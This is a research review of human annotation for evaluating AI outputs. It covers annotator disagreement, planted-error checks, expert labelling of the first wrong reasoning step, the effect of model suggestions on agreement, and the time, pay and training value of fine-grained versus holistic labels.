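Suppose P marks something in just one sentence of Answer A, and Q marks nothing. That could happen for at least four reasons.

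| Cause | What P marks | Why Q doesn't mark it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | "1896" in sentence 2, as a false date | Q read too quickly to notice the date | More time, or a second reader |
| False mark | "Red Sea" in sentence 1, because P thinks the canal ends in the Persian Gulf | Q knows the sentence is true | A check of the marks against a source |
| Unclear guideline | Sentence 4, as irrelevant | The instructions don't mention related background, and Q assumed it was allowed | A clearer rule |
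| Difference of judgment | Sentence 3, as too brief an explanation | Q finds the explanation long enough | None, or a record of both views |

P and Q agree on three of the four sentences each time, so raw agreement is 0.75. Kappa is 0 because an annotator who marks nothing agrees that often with anyone who marks one sentence. Span F1 is also 0.

A remedy for disagreement can do harm if it addresses the wrong cause. For example, a rule that explanations must have at least two sentences would make P and Q agree about sentence 3, but the researcher would no longer learn that readers want different amounts of detail. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) classifies causes of disagreement by whether they lie in the text, the task or the annotator, and adds that these causes can interact.

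### Errors planted in translations

The most direct way to measure how often annotators miss errors is to put an error into a text and count how many annotators mark it. Kocmi and colleagues did this as an attention check when they compared ESA with MQM. They replaced part of a translation with random words, so that a sentence about postponing a meeting ended in "squirrels tense". Each annotator saw both the intact and the damaged version among 100 segments.

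| | MQM | ESA |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator marked the planted words | 76% | 56% |
| Intact version had fewer marks | 70% | 54% |
| Intact version had the better score | 78% | 86% |

MQM annotators left about a quarter of these errors unmarked, and ESA annotators left nearly half. Mistakes in real translations are usually much subtler than random words, so annotators probably miss more of them. The gap between the protocols is harder to interpret because the MQM annotators were different people, all experienced in marking errors.

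ESA annotators did better on scores than on marks because they choose the score themselves. An annotator who sees that a sentence has become nonsense can lower its score without highlighting anything. On average, the intact versions scored 79.5 and the damaged ones 52.6.

The figures allow a rough estimate of how often this happened. Suppose everyone who marked the planted words also scored the intact version higher. That accounts for 56 of the 86 percentage points, so the other 30 must come from the 44% of cases where the planted words went unmarked. If annotators who missed the damage favoured each version equally often, the intact version won half of those cases by chance. The damage must then have been noticed but not marked in 16 of the 44 percentage points, and missed in the other 28. In total, ESA annotators would have noticed about 72% of the planted errors, close to the 76% that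 MQM annotators marked.

An MQM score depends only on the errors an annotator marks. An annotator who misses the planted words but marks a doubtful comma only in the damaged version can still correctly give that version a lower score. This may not matter to a researcher who wants to rank translation systems. But a developer who trains a model on the marked spans and treats unmarked text as correct would teach the model to accept the planted words.

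### Expert checks of marked spans

Planting errors in a text shows how many errors annotators miss, but not how many of their marks are false. Someone has to review the marks to find the false ones. Kasner and colleagues reviewed 108 spans marked by crowd workers and rejected 29% of them. They judged another four only partly correct and couldn't decide about seven.

With so few spans, the true share of false marks could be from about 21% to 38%. Seven of the paper's authors divided the checking among themselves and discussed unclear cases, but no two of them checked the same span independently. They also appear to have sampled equally from each error category, as they did for marks by language models. Equal sampling would give rare categories too much weight.

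The workers also missed much of the faulty text. The researchers checked the language models' marks, and the marks they judged correct had only a 51% overlap with the workers' marks, measured in characters, or 24% if the category also had to match.

### Finding the first wrong step

Mathematics should make it easier to separate mistakes from opinions, because experts can check whether a step is valid. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level training read solutions by language models and identified the first step that contained an error, or said there was none. Three experts initially labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth were added until three had given the same label. The researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because no three of the five experts agreed.

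Zheng and colleagues' figures allow an estimate of how often a single expert was wrong, which they don't report. If a solution needed four experts, one of their labels differed from the final one, and if it needed five, two did.

| Source of problems | First three experts agreed: solutions with an error | First three experts agreed: solutions without one | Single labels that differed: solutions with an error | Single labels that differed: solutions without one |
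|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 13% | 2% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 59.4% | 91.9% | 16% | 4% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 19% | 7% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% | 21% | 8% |

The experts were trained and had a reference solution for each problem. Even so, about 14% of their labels on the solutions that the researchers kept differed from the final label. On each discarded solution, at least three of the five experts were wrong if only one label is correct. Including the discarded solutions raises the estimated error rate to nearly a third, assuming that the final labels are right.

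Other collections have lower rates, partly because they exclude more of the difficult cases or weaker annotators. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), three people looked for the first error in logical and scientific reasoning. One of the three dissented on 8% to 28% of solutions, depending on the group, or about 3% to 9% of labels. These figures exclude solutions on which all three still disagreed after a round of cross-checking. *MathDebugger* (2025) excluded annotators whose labels of mathematical errors were less than 90% accurate, judged against reviewers' consensus.

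Experts agree much more often on whether a solution contains an error than on where the error starts. In a pilot study reported in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators labelled 18 solutions to hard physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 85.9% on whether the reasoning contained an error, but only 43.4% on the exact step where it started. Counting neighbouring steps as a match raised this last figure to 64.3%.

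Some of these differences come from the rules rather than carelessness. The biggest source of disagreement in the physics pilot was exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach, finds it doesn't work and drops it. Yeadon and colleagues then wrote a rule that only false claims made while exploring count as errors, not the exploring itself.

Projects also define errors differently. Zheng and colleagues counted a missing justification if it affected whether the solution was valid, and otherwise encouraged experts to use their own judgment. Yeadon and colleagues didn't count a plausible claim as false just because it lacked a proof. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) asked for the first major mistake, which included any step the model would have to undo to reach the right answer, even a true one. Two experts who fully understand the mathematics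 could name different steps if they used different definitions.

Checking labels against final answers doesn't fully show whether the labels are correct. Zheng and colleagues found that experts had accepted every step of a solution with a wrong final answer in fewer than 1% of cases. This figure may understate how often experts miss errors, because they had the reference answers and so knew that there was an error to find. The check also can't show whether they identified the right step. Experts found errors in 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct final answers, so a correct answer doesn't mean that the reasoning is sound.

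The reference answer may itself be wrong. When Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 published physics questions, they found 16 with an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. An annotator who solved one of these correctly would be marked wrong for disagreeing with the answer key.

### What translators change when they review marks

Researchers can also look for omissions by letting annotators edit a finished set of marks. For *MQM Re-Annotation*, three professional translators first marked each news translation. One of the three then reviewed their own marks, and the other two reviewed each other's. Translators also reviewed marks by automatic systems built on language models. Nobody told them where the marks came from. The table gives each action as a percentage of the original marks, averaged over reviewers.

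| Language and action | Own marks | Another translator's | Automatic system's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English: kept | 81.3% | 61.9% | 48.0% |
| Chinese to English: changed | 7.8% | 12.8% | 23.3% |
| Chinese to English: deleted | 10.9% | 25.3% | 28.7% |
| Chinese to English: added | 30.1% | 59.2% | 173.8% |
| English to German: kept | 83.4% | 67.3% | 47.5% |
| English to German: changed | 6.4% | 11.7% | 27.6% |
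| English to German: deleted | 10.2% | 20.9% | 24.9% |
| English to German: added | 41.0% | 54.6% | 202.1% |

Translators who reviewed their own error marks deleted about one in ten but added three or four for every ten already there. If all the marks left after this review were real errors, the first reading had found about 75% of them for Chinese and 69% for German. Most of the change therefore came from errors that the translator had overlooked at first but recognised on a second reading. Some of the new marks may be false, because a reviewer may feel obliged to find something, but the second reading probably missed errors too.

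These results help explain why the MQM annotators in Kocmi and colleagues' study marked such different errors when they repeated the task without seeing their earlier marks. The translators here could see their marks and left more than 80% of them unchanged. People seem to accept many marks that they wouldn't make again from scratch. Either they overlook errors when they start again, or they trust the marks already on the screen.

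To test how far reviewers trust existing marks, the researchers added false ones to one document per language. They marked random stretches of one or two words as major errors, avoiding anything that any of the three translators had marked. Reviewers deleted 82.3% of these false marks in the Chinese set and 70.8% in the German set. They kept 12.8% and 24.8% unchanged, compared with 61.9% and 67.3% of another translator's marks, so most reviewers were judging what they saw. But one German reviewer kept 78.8% of the false marks, and so would appear to agree with almost any colleague whose marks they reviewed.

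The planted marks also help estimate how many of the translators' own marks a colleague would reject. Reviewers deleted 25.3% of another translator's marks in the Chinese set. If they missed bad marks as often as they missed the planted ones, the share they would reject after careful thought is 25.3 / 0.823, or about 31%. The same calculation gives 30% for German, and both figures are close to the 29% of crowd workers' marks that Kasner and colleagues rejected. Some of the deletions, however, must reflect differences of opinion about style.

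### Real agreement and borrowed agreement

If one annotator reviews another's marks and keeps most of them, their agreement will rise even if the reviewer barely reads the text. *MQM Re-Annotation* avoids this problem by comparing groups that have no members in common and haven't seen each other's work. It compares marks that one translator made and reviewed with marks that a second translator made and a third reviewed.

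Agreement still rose, with character F1 going from 0.31 without any review to 0.36 with review in both groups for Chinese, and from 0.32 to 0.39 for German. Part of this increase is automatic, because people who highlight more text overlap more often by chance. But the groups also agreed more often about which of two translations was better, or whether they were equal (from 53% to 57% of the time for Chinese and from 57% to 66% for German). These gains are modest, but they can't have come from translators copying each other.

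Agreement rose far more when Sahitaj and colleagues gave annotators suggestions from a language model, but it is much less clear that this agreement is real. In a second round of their propaganda study, annotators saw passages the model had picked out of a tweet, with a technique labelled for each passage, and then chose one technique for the whole tweet. Alpha for the 14 techniques rose from 0.12 to 0.59, and the share of tweets on which all three annotators agreed rose from 7.6% to 47.9%.

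The researchers hid the model's label for the whole tweet to keep the human choices independent, but the majority choice still matched that label with a kappa of 0.84. Annotators could often guess the hidden label from the labels they did see. In tweets with at least three marked passages, the first passage's label matched it 77% of the time. If each annotator adopted the same visible suggestion in 78% of cases, all three would agree on about 47% of tweets (0.78³) without interpreting them any more alike.

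This doesn't prove that the annotators copied the model's suggestions. The marked passages may have drawn their attention to the same relevant words, which would be an improvement. The two rounds also differed in other ways. The researchers replaced the most experienced annotator and chose the second set of tweets to balance the techniques that the model had found. Including a few deliberately false suggestions would have shown how much of the agreement came from copying. Another test would be to give each annotator suggestions from a different model, so that copying would be less likely to make them agree.

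Suggestions from a model don't always have such a strong effect. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, translators working unaided marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems. Translators who started from a system's marks still looked for more errors, and ended with roughly 2.5 marks for each original one in Chinese and 2.8 in German. Their marks also agreed slightly better with the reviewed human marks than those of the unaided translators. The translators were professionals who regularly marked translation errors, and less experienced people might rely on the suggestions more.

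### Disagreement as information

Some researchers think that finding the right label is the wrong aim for many tasks. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates errors, such as carelessness, misread instructions and faults in the interface, from variation that comes from ambiguity or subjective judgment. Better training and clearer guidelines can reduce the errors, but on this view researchers should keep the variation. CH-Wang and colleagues take a similar position on the passages that people like and dislike.

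In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers should choose between two approaches before collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, people give their own beliefs, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one belief, which the researcher has written into the guidelines. A social media company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive labels, because its moderators' own opinions are irrelevant. If the researcher doesn't choose, the labels neither measure what people think nor reflect a consistent rule.

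They tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three sets of instructions, 20 to each, and having them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

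Annotators agreed much more when they had detailed guidelines, but a short definition made no difference. Those given the short definition disagreed about much the same posts as those asked for their own opinion, which suggests that they fell back on personal views. The length of the instructions may matter more than whether a question sounds objective. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than comparisons between separate collections of labels.

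The 20 people with detailed guidelines agreed about what the guidelines said, not necessarily about what is hateful.

What a disagreement means depends on which approach the researcher chose. Under prescriptive annotation, it means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. Under descriptive annotation, it may be a real difference in belief or a mistake, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that no one can tell which from the labels alone. They therefore argue that kappa can't measure the quality of descriptive data. Representing a population's beliefs would also take dozens or hundreds of people per item, far more than the two to five who judge most AI outputs.

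Kocmi and colleagues apply this distinction to translation, describing ESA as closer to descriptive annotation and MQM, with its fixed categories, as closer to prescriptive. If so, MQM did not produce the agreement that the hate speech guidelines did, since different annotators seldom gave the same error the same severity and category. Annotators can't tell from a list of categories whether a slightly awkward phrase is an error.

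### How much disagreement about preferences is taste

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why people prefer different chatbot answers. They used two datasets with several judgments per pair of answers, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, leaving out cases where every annotator saw a tie or only a slight difference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and listed the likely causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair.

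| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that individual taste and similar factors influenced more than 75% of disagreements, so reward models shouldn't treat dissenting votes as noise. These causes are plausible, but the researchers inferred them from the answers without asking the annotators. If an annotator chose at random between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one, any resulting disagreement would look like a difference in taste. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

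Annotators are most likely to miss something when an answer contains errors. One annotator may have noticed a false claim that another missed, or both may have seen it and disagreed about how much it mattered. Annotators can also miss things in pairs where a difference in taste is likely. The study is therefore good evidence that people often have reasons to disagree, but weaker evidence about how often those reasons caused the disagreement.

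### Telling a considered view from a slip

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators read 500 pairs of statements and decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The annotators could choose more than one label, and wrote a sentence to explain each. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each one made sense.

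In one pair of statements, the first was that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second was that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator wrote that the second followed from the first, apparently after misreading cents as dollars, and later rejected this label, as did everyone else. Another labeled the statements contradictory because 5 cents is not $5. That annotator also later rejected the label, but two others accepted it. An explanation can therefore seem reasonable to other people even when its author considers it a mistake.

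Annotators rejected 11% of their own explanations, and 37.6% of the pairs had at least one label that everyone who chose it later withdrew. Removing what annotators had withdrawn raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Alpha was 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only what at least two of the other three annotators accepted, but this increase is weaker evidence of error, because removing unpopular labels raises agreement even when the minority is right. After annotators' own withdrawals, the pairs still had an average of 1.5 different labels, so a good deal of the disagreement was deliberate.

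The method may overstate agreement, because annotators saw their colleagues' explanations alongside their own and some may have changed their minds to fit in. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also chose pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the proportions don't apply to ordinary labels.

A researcher can also look for stable patterns in who disagrees with whom. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide disagreement into the difficulty of the item, an annotator's lasting tendencies, passing lapses, and differences in interpretation. To separate these, several people need to label the same items, preferably more than once, because lapses should vary between attempts while a considered view should stay the same.

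When Chew and colleagues applied this approach to the judgments in *VariErr NLI*, differences in the four judges' strictness mattered slightly more than differences between items. A typical judge accepted a typical explanation about 91% of the time. Under the model, a judge one standard deviation stricter would accept it about 76% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient about 97%. Some pairs of judges also accepted each other's explanations more often than their general strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement in this task reflects stable individual views, though four people are too few to estimate such differences precisely.

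A stable view isn't necessarily a valid one, as they acknowledge. Two annotators may consistently agree because they use the same poor shortcut or lack knowledge that their colleagues have. If P believes that the Suez Canal ends in the Persian Gulf, P will mark sentence 1 as false today and again in two months, and give a sincere explanation both times. Repeated labels would make P look reliable, and the researcher would have to check the geography to find the mistake.

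## What each kind of label costs and what an hour of work buys

Every way of reducing disagreement between annotators takes paid time. A second annotator has to read the same text, and a panel of experts costs more than one annotator. Researchers could instead spend that money on simpler labels from more people, or on labels for more outputs. Fine-grained labels can therefore be more consistent than holistic ones and still be a poor use of the budget.

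### Reported times

Six studies timed two or more kinds of labelling on similar material.

| Study | Quicker task | Slower task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Six comparisons among four outputs: about 6 minutes | One output marked and corrected: about 6 minutes | 1.0 |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | One comparison of two long answers: 419 seconds | The comparison plus marked spans and reasons in both answers: 455 seconds | 1.09 |
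| Kocmi and colleagues | One segment under ESA: 34 seconds | One segment under MQM: 49 seconds | 1.44 |
| *Contrastive ESA* | One segment, three translations on screen: 53.7 seconds | One segment, one translation on screen: 77.8 seconds | 1.45 |
| Bologna and colleagues | One whole answer rated: 239.3 seconds | Six of its sentences rated: 459.8 seconds | 1.92 |
| Scheurer and colleagues | One comparison: 61.5 seconds | One written comment: 182.5 seconds. One ideal summary: 195.5 seconds | 2.97 and 3.18 |

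Times are comparable only within a row. In *Contrastive ESA*, annotators working under the same protocol with one translation on the screen took 167.3 seconds per segment in one experiment and 77.8 in another, because the annotators and translation systems were different.

The studies also measured time differently. Scheurer and colleagues ignored times under 20 seconds or over 420 seconds. That rule probably removed some very quick comparisons and some very slow comments, so the real gap may be wider than the table shows. Kocmi and colleagues used medians because their annotators took breaks of up to several hours. The table gives the average of the annotators' medians. Pooling all segments instead gives medians of 29 seconds for ESA and 38 seconds for MQM, which lowers the ratio to 1.31.

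Both tasks in the first row took six minutes. In that time, an annotator produced either six preferences among four outputs or, for a single answer, a list of its errors, the source sentences it should have used, and a corrected version. Marking errors therefore took four times as long per output. But the six preferences aren't six separate pieces of information, because if an annotator is consistent, one ranking of the four outputs determines them all.

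### Why reading time matters

An annotator has to read the request, the output and often a source document before giving any label. Suppose that, after reading, choosing the better output takes 20 seconds and marking its errors takes 120. With 30 seconds of reading, the finer label takes three times as long in total (150 seconds against 50), but with 400 seconds of reading it takes only 1.24 times as long (520 against 420).

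This probably explains much of the difference between the second and last rows of the table. Scheurer and colleagues used Reddit posts and summaries of at most 48 tokens, or roughly 35 words, so writing a comment took much longer than reading the summary. CH-Wang and colleagues used long answers to deliberately difficult questions about a source document. They argue that choosing between two of these answers already requires annotators to read carefully and form reasons, so recording the reasons adds little work.

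The physicians' times can be used to estimate roughly how much of the work is reading. If judging a whole answer takes as long as judging one sentence, the five extra judgments took 459.8 − 239.3 = 220.5 seconds, or 44 seconds each, which leaves about 195 seconds for reading the question and answer. A whole answer probably takes longer to judge than a sentence, so the true reading time is likely lower. The physicians found sentence ratings harder and more mentally demanding but less frustrating, and they were about equally confident in both kinds of rating.

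Krishna and colleagues timed annotators as they labeled individual clauses in summaries of long stories. Without hints about where to look in the source, annotators took a median of 115.6 seconds per clause for the first five clauses and 41.4 seconds across all clauses. They were learning the story as they went, and nearly all said they had to read the whole document first.

Showing several translations together saves time partly because annotators read the source only once. In *Contrastive ESA*, showing three translations together cut the time per segment by 31%. But annotators also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, so the time per marked error fell by only 13%, from 40.5 to 35.3 seconds. If the errors they left unmarked were real, part of the saving came from less thorough annotation. The saving also varied with the material, as time per segment fell from 81.1 to 43.0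 seconds for news but didn't fall for social media posts.

### Pay

Kocmi and colleagues paid MQM experts twice the hourly wage of the ESA annotators. An MQM segment also took 1.44 times as long as an ESA segment, so it cost 2.88 times as much in wages. At equal speed, MQM would still have cost twice as much, so the difference in pay mattered more than the difference in speed.

The physicians earned $25 an hour, so a whole-answer rating cost about $1.66 and a set of six sentence ratings about $3.19. Wu and colleagues paid $1.65 per question for either task, which came to $16.50 an hour. For the 3,353 questions they set aside for feedback, each kind of label would have taken about 335 hours and cost about $5,500. In the original question collection, writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes, which would cost about $4.13 at $16.50 an hour.

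Cheap labels can end up costing more than expensive ones if they are often wrong. On the screening test by Krishna and colleagues, crowd workers were right 62% of the time and freelance writers 90%. If the crowd workers' errors were independent, it would take a majority vote of about 27 of them to match one freelancer. The freelancers earned $15 to $16.50 an hour, so crowd labels would have had to cost about 60 cents an hour to match them on price. The errors were probably not independent, since people who skim a long story tend to miss the same things, so extra votes would help even less.

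### A break-even test

A researcher who finds that one kind of label takes twice as long can ask whether it is better than two of the other kind. The Spearman–Brown formula gives an answer. Suppose that outputs vary in true quality with variance T, and that each label adds independent noise with variance N. One label then has reliability r = T / (T + N). Averaging k labels leaves T as it is and divides the noise by k, so the reliability of the average is T / (T + N/k), which is the same as

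k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a fine-grained label takes k times as long as a holistic one, an annotator could produce k holistic labels in the same time. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of k holistic labels has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one. The fine-grained label is the better use of the time only if its own reliability is higher than that. If r is 0.50, a fine-grained label that takes 1.92 times as long must exceed 0.96 / 1.46, or 0.66, and one that takes 1.09 times as long must exceed 0.545 / 1.045, or 0.52.

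The table gives the break-even reliability for other starting points. The third column is the example just given.

| Cost of the more detailed label relative to the simpler one | Simpler label has reliability 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 (comparison with marked spans, by time) | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 1.44 (MQM instead of ESA, by time) | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 1.92 (six sentences instead of a whole answer, by time) | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
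| 2.88 (MQM instead of ESA, by wages) | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

The test assumes that both labels measure the same quality. If whole-answer ratings of correctness also reflect omissions and sentence ratings don't, as may have happened with the physicians, the more reliable label could still be the wrong one to buy. The test also assumes that annotators are equally reliable and that their errors are independent, so the extra holistic labels must come from different people. If those people share a bias, the formula overstates what the extra labels are worth. Kappa and alpha are only rough substitutes for reliability, and Randolph's kappa is a poor one.

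For the physicians' correctness labels, the choice of kappa coefficient determines whether sentence-level labels are worth paying for. Randolph's kappa is 0.74 for whole answers, which gives a break-even value of 0.85, and the combined sentence ratings exceed it at 0.88. The kappas estimated from label shares are about 0.2 for whole answers and about 0 for sentences. With these, the break-even value is 0.32 and the sentence ratings fall far below it. For relevance, the sentence ratings fall short with either coefficient.

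A researcher who knows the agreement but not the time can use the same test to calculate how much longer a fine-grained label can take and still be worth it. Averaging k labels multiplies the odds, r / (1 − r), by k, so the limit is the ratio of the two labels' odds. When Qin and colleagues compared overall scores with single requirements, kappa was 0.284 for overall scores (odds of 0.40) and 0.532 for single requirements (odds of 1.14). Checking requirements is therefore worth it if it takes less than about 2.9 times as long as giving an overall score. That seems achievable for instructions with four or five requirements, because the annotator reads the output only once. In the study by Song and colleagues, alpha for English to German was 0.240 for plain ranking and 0.359 for side-by-side MQM, so marking errors would have to take less than 1.8 times as long as ranking. For Chinese to English,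 the limit is only 1.07 times, and marking every error in two translations almost certainly takes longer than that.

Better instructions can reduce noise more than spending the same time on extra labels. In the smaller experiment in *Contrastive ESA*, the new scale, guidelines and tutorial raised the time per segment by 11%, from 151.0 to 167.3 seconds, and disagreement fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. If the noise variance is proportional to the square of the disagreement, it fell by 29%, whereas spending 11% more time on extra labels would have reduced it by only 10%. This assumes that disagreement didn't fall because annotators used a narrower range of the scale.

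### When more outputs are better than more labels

The break-even test assumes that the researcher has a fixed set of outputs and wants a reliable score for each one. Many evaluations need only a system's average score, and a language model can produce new outputs at almost no cost. A researcher with more money can label new outputs instead of relabelling old ones.

With one label per output, the variance of a system's average is (T + N) / n, where n is the number of outputs. A fine-grained label that takes k times as long reduces n by a factor of k, so T + N must fall by the same factor to compensate. The fine-grained label's reliability must therefore exceed k × r, which is a much stricter condition. If r is 0.50, the label needs a reliability above 0.96 when it takes 1.92 times as long, and above 0.545 when it takes 1.09 times as long.

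Even a perfect label can't remove the real variation in quality between outputs. An annotator who spends ten minutes on one answer learns nothing about how the system handles the next question. Very detailed labels therefore make most sense when outputs are scarce, or when the researcher wants to know what is wrong with them. Questions from real patients with reference answers from doctors, for example, are scarce.

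Reading time pulls in the other direction. Once an annotator has spent 20 minutes on a story, it would be wasteful to ask for one label and move on. If reading takes F seconds and each part takes c seconds to judge, the number of parts per output that gives the most precise system average is

√((F / c) × (W / T))

Here W is the variance of labels within an output, which comes from noise and from real differences between its parts, and T is the variance between outputs. With the rough figures for the physicians, F / c is 195 / 44, or 4.4. If W is four times T, the best number of sentences to label per answer is about four. This number rises with the length of the source text and falls when the parts of an output are similar.

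### Labelling only part of an output

Partial annotation means labelling only a sample of the parts. Krishna and colleagues tested it by drawing random subsets of the clauses their annotators had already judged. Scores based on half the clauses had a Kendall correlation of between 0.78 and 0.89 with the full scores (the paper's abstract quotes the upper figure). The spread between annotators rose by 30 to 40%, which would take it from 6.8 to about 9 points for the story summaries and from 7.3 to about 10 for the biomedical ones. Both would still be below the spread of the whole-summary ratings.

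Bologna and colleagues also compared scores from rating three sentences per answer with scores from rating six, and found a Spearman correlation above 0.8. Variance between physicians was lower with three sentences than with whole-answer ratings for correctness and communicating risks, but slightly higher for relevance.

Some of this correlation is automatic, because the sample is part of the total it is compared with. Even if the parts of an output were unrelated, a random half would have a Spearman correlation of about 0.7 with the whole and a Kendall correlation of about 0.5. The clause result is well above these values, but the sentence result is less impressive. The six sentences were also themselves a sample, from answers that sometimes had eight or more.

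Rating fewer sentences also saves less than Bologna and colleagues suggest. They describe rating three sentences as costing half as much as rating six, and about the same as rating the whole answer. They had no condition in which physicians rated only three sentences, so they appear to have halved the time for six. But a physician who rates three sentences still has to read the question and the answer. At an estimated 195 seconds for reading and 44 per judgment, rating three sentences would take about 327 seconds, which is 71% of the time for six and 37% more than the time for a whole-answer rating. For the long stories, by a similar estimate from the reported medians, judging 10 clauses instead of 20 would save about a third of the time.

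Rating only a sample of an answer's sentences is most likely to miss rare errors. Suppose an eight-sentence answer contains one wrong dose. A physician who rates six randomly chosen sentences will see it 75% of the time, and one who rates three will see it 37.5% of the time. If one answer in ten has such an error, a study that samples three sentences per answer would find it in fewer than one in 25, even if the physicians never made a mistake. The average share of correct sentences remains accurate over many answers, because every sentence in an answer is equally likely to be chosen. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that partial annotation may not work well for summaries with very few errors, but say that systems at the time made many. Newer models make fewer, so this limitation probably matters more now than in 2023.

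A sample of an answer's sentences is also of limited use for training on where the errors are, because a developer can't assume the unsampled sentences are correct.

### What the labels are worth in training

Besides reliability, developers care about how much a model improves for each hour of annotation. A label can improve the model even if a second annotator would have given a different one.

Wu and colleagues came close to comparing the two kinds of label at equal cost. For the same money, fine-grained labels produced a model with fewer errors than holistic labels did, though its small lead in overall preferences could be due to chance.

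In the study by Scheurer and colleagues, annotators could produce about 59 comparisons, 20 comments or 18 ideal summaries in an hour. Against human-written summaries, training on the ideal summaries gave a win rate of 28.9%, and training on summaries rewritten from comments gave 31.3%, so comments did at least as well and took slightly less time. Each comparison took a third of the time, and comparisons led to better summaries than either. But using them to choose the best of 64 candidates shifts some of the cost from annotators to computing, which the developer pays for with every new request.

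CH-Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of marked spans. They took documents from Yelp reviews, news, Wikipedia and research papers on AI, had GPT-4.1 write difficult questions about them, and collected pairs of answers from Llama 3.1, a small open model. Four annotators marked the spans they liked and disliked in both answers, ticked reasons from a list, and then said which answer was better. On average, they marked 0.5 liked and 4.7 disliked spans per answer and ticked 3.8 reasons per span.

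All four annotators labelled a shared set of 100 items. Fleiss' kappa was 0.47 for the comparisons, while agreement on exact spans and their reasons was negligible. The researchers argue that this low agreement on spans and reasons doesn't mean the annotators disagreed, because nobody had told them to mark everything, and they might have endorsed one another's marks if asked. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't check it with the annotators.

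Llama then rewrote the disliked spans in each marked answer one at a time, from left to right. Each new version became the preferred answer in a training pair, and the version before it became the rejected one. The researchers trained models on several kinds of pair, and people compared the models' answers to 40 new requests. The table gives the resulting Elo scores, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one.

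| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo from human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 |
| Preferred answer against the other answer | 277 | 1465 |
| Original against a version with the first disliked span rewritten | 277 | 1525 |
| Original against the fully rewritten version | 277 | 1612 |
| Each version against the next, random selection | 277 | 1620 |
| Each version against the next, all of them | 1,303 | 1634 |

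The model trained on all the rewriting steps scored 169 points higher than the one trained on ordinary comparisons, so people should prefer its answer about 73% of the time. The 95% interval is 4 to 247 points, or a preference rate of 51% to 81%. With an automatic judge, the gap was 253 points. The marked spans would fail the break-even test because annotator agreement on them was negligible, yet training on them improved the model more than training on comparisons, which had moderate agreement. Two annotators who mark different faults in an answer may both help repair it.

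However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the human marks. The answers may have improved partly because the rewriting model had a second attempt. In the study by Scheurer and colleagues, rewriting improved summaries nearly as much when the model hadn't seen the comments. CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test Llama's rewrites without human marks. Their comparison model also skipped a preliminary training step that the other preference-trained models received, which used the rewritten answers. This step alone didn't improve the original model (1377 against 1383), so it probably explains little of the gap, though it could have made later training more effective.

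### How the 419 seconds arose

The claim that marking spans adds almost no time depends on the times of 455 and 419 seconds. CH-Wang and colleagues logged how long annotators spent on each item and dropped outliers, but they don't describe a separate group of annotators, or a separate set of items, for comparison alone. In their instructions, the annotator compares the answers only after marking both and ticking the reasons, so a timestamp from within the same session would not show how long a comparison takes on its own.

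The 36-second difference also seems too short for the marking. A typical pair had about ten marked spans and 40 ticked boxes, so even without stopping to think, an annotator would have to select a span and tick four boxes every three and a half seconds. If annotators did make plain comparisons in a separate condition, they must have used most of the time saved to deliberate, perhaps because they had no marks to rely on. Otherwise, the 419 seconds may include some of the marking.

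The true ratio could therefore be well above 1.09. If a plain comparison took 240 seconds, for example, the ratio would be 1.9, close to the one for physicians. The spans might still be worth the extra time, given the difference in the trained models, but a budget that assumes they add only 9% could be too low.

### Ten pairs for the price of one

CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their method yields 10.4 training pairs per item, one from the comparison and 4.7 from the disliked spans in each of the two answers. Each item takes 455 seconds, or 44 seconds per pair, which is more than nine times faster than ordinary comparisons. They caution in a footnote against simply counting pairs, and their results support this.

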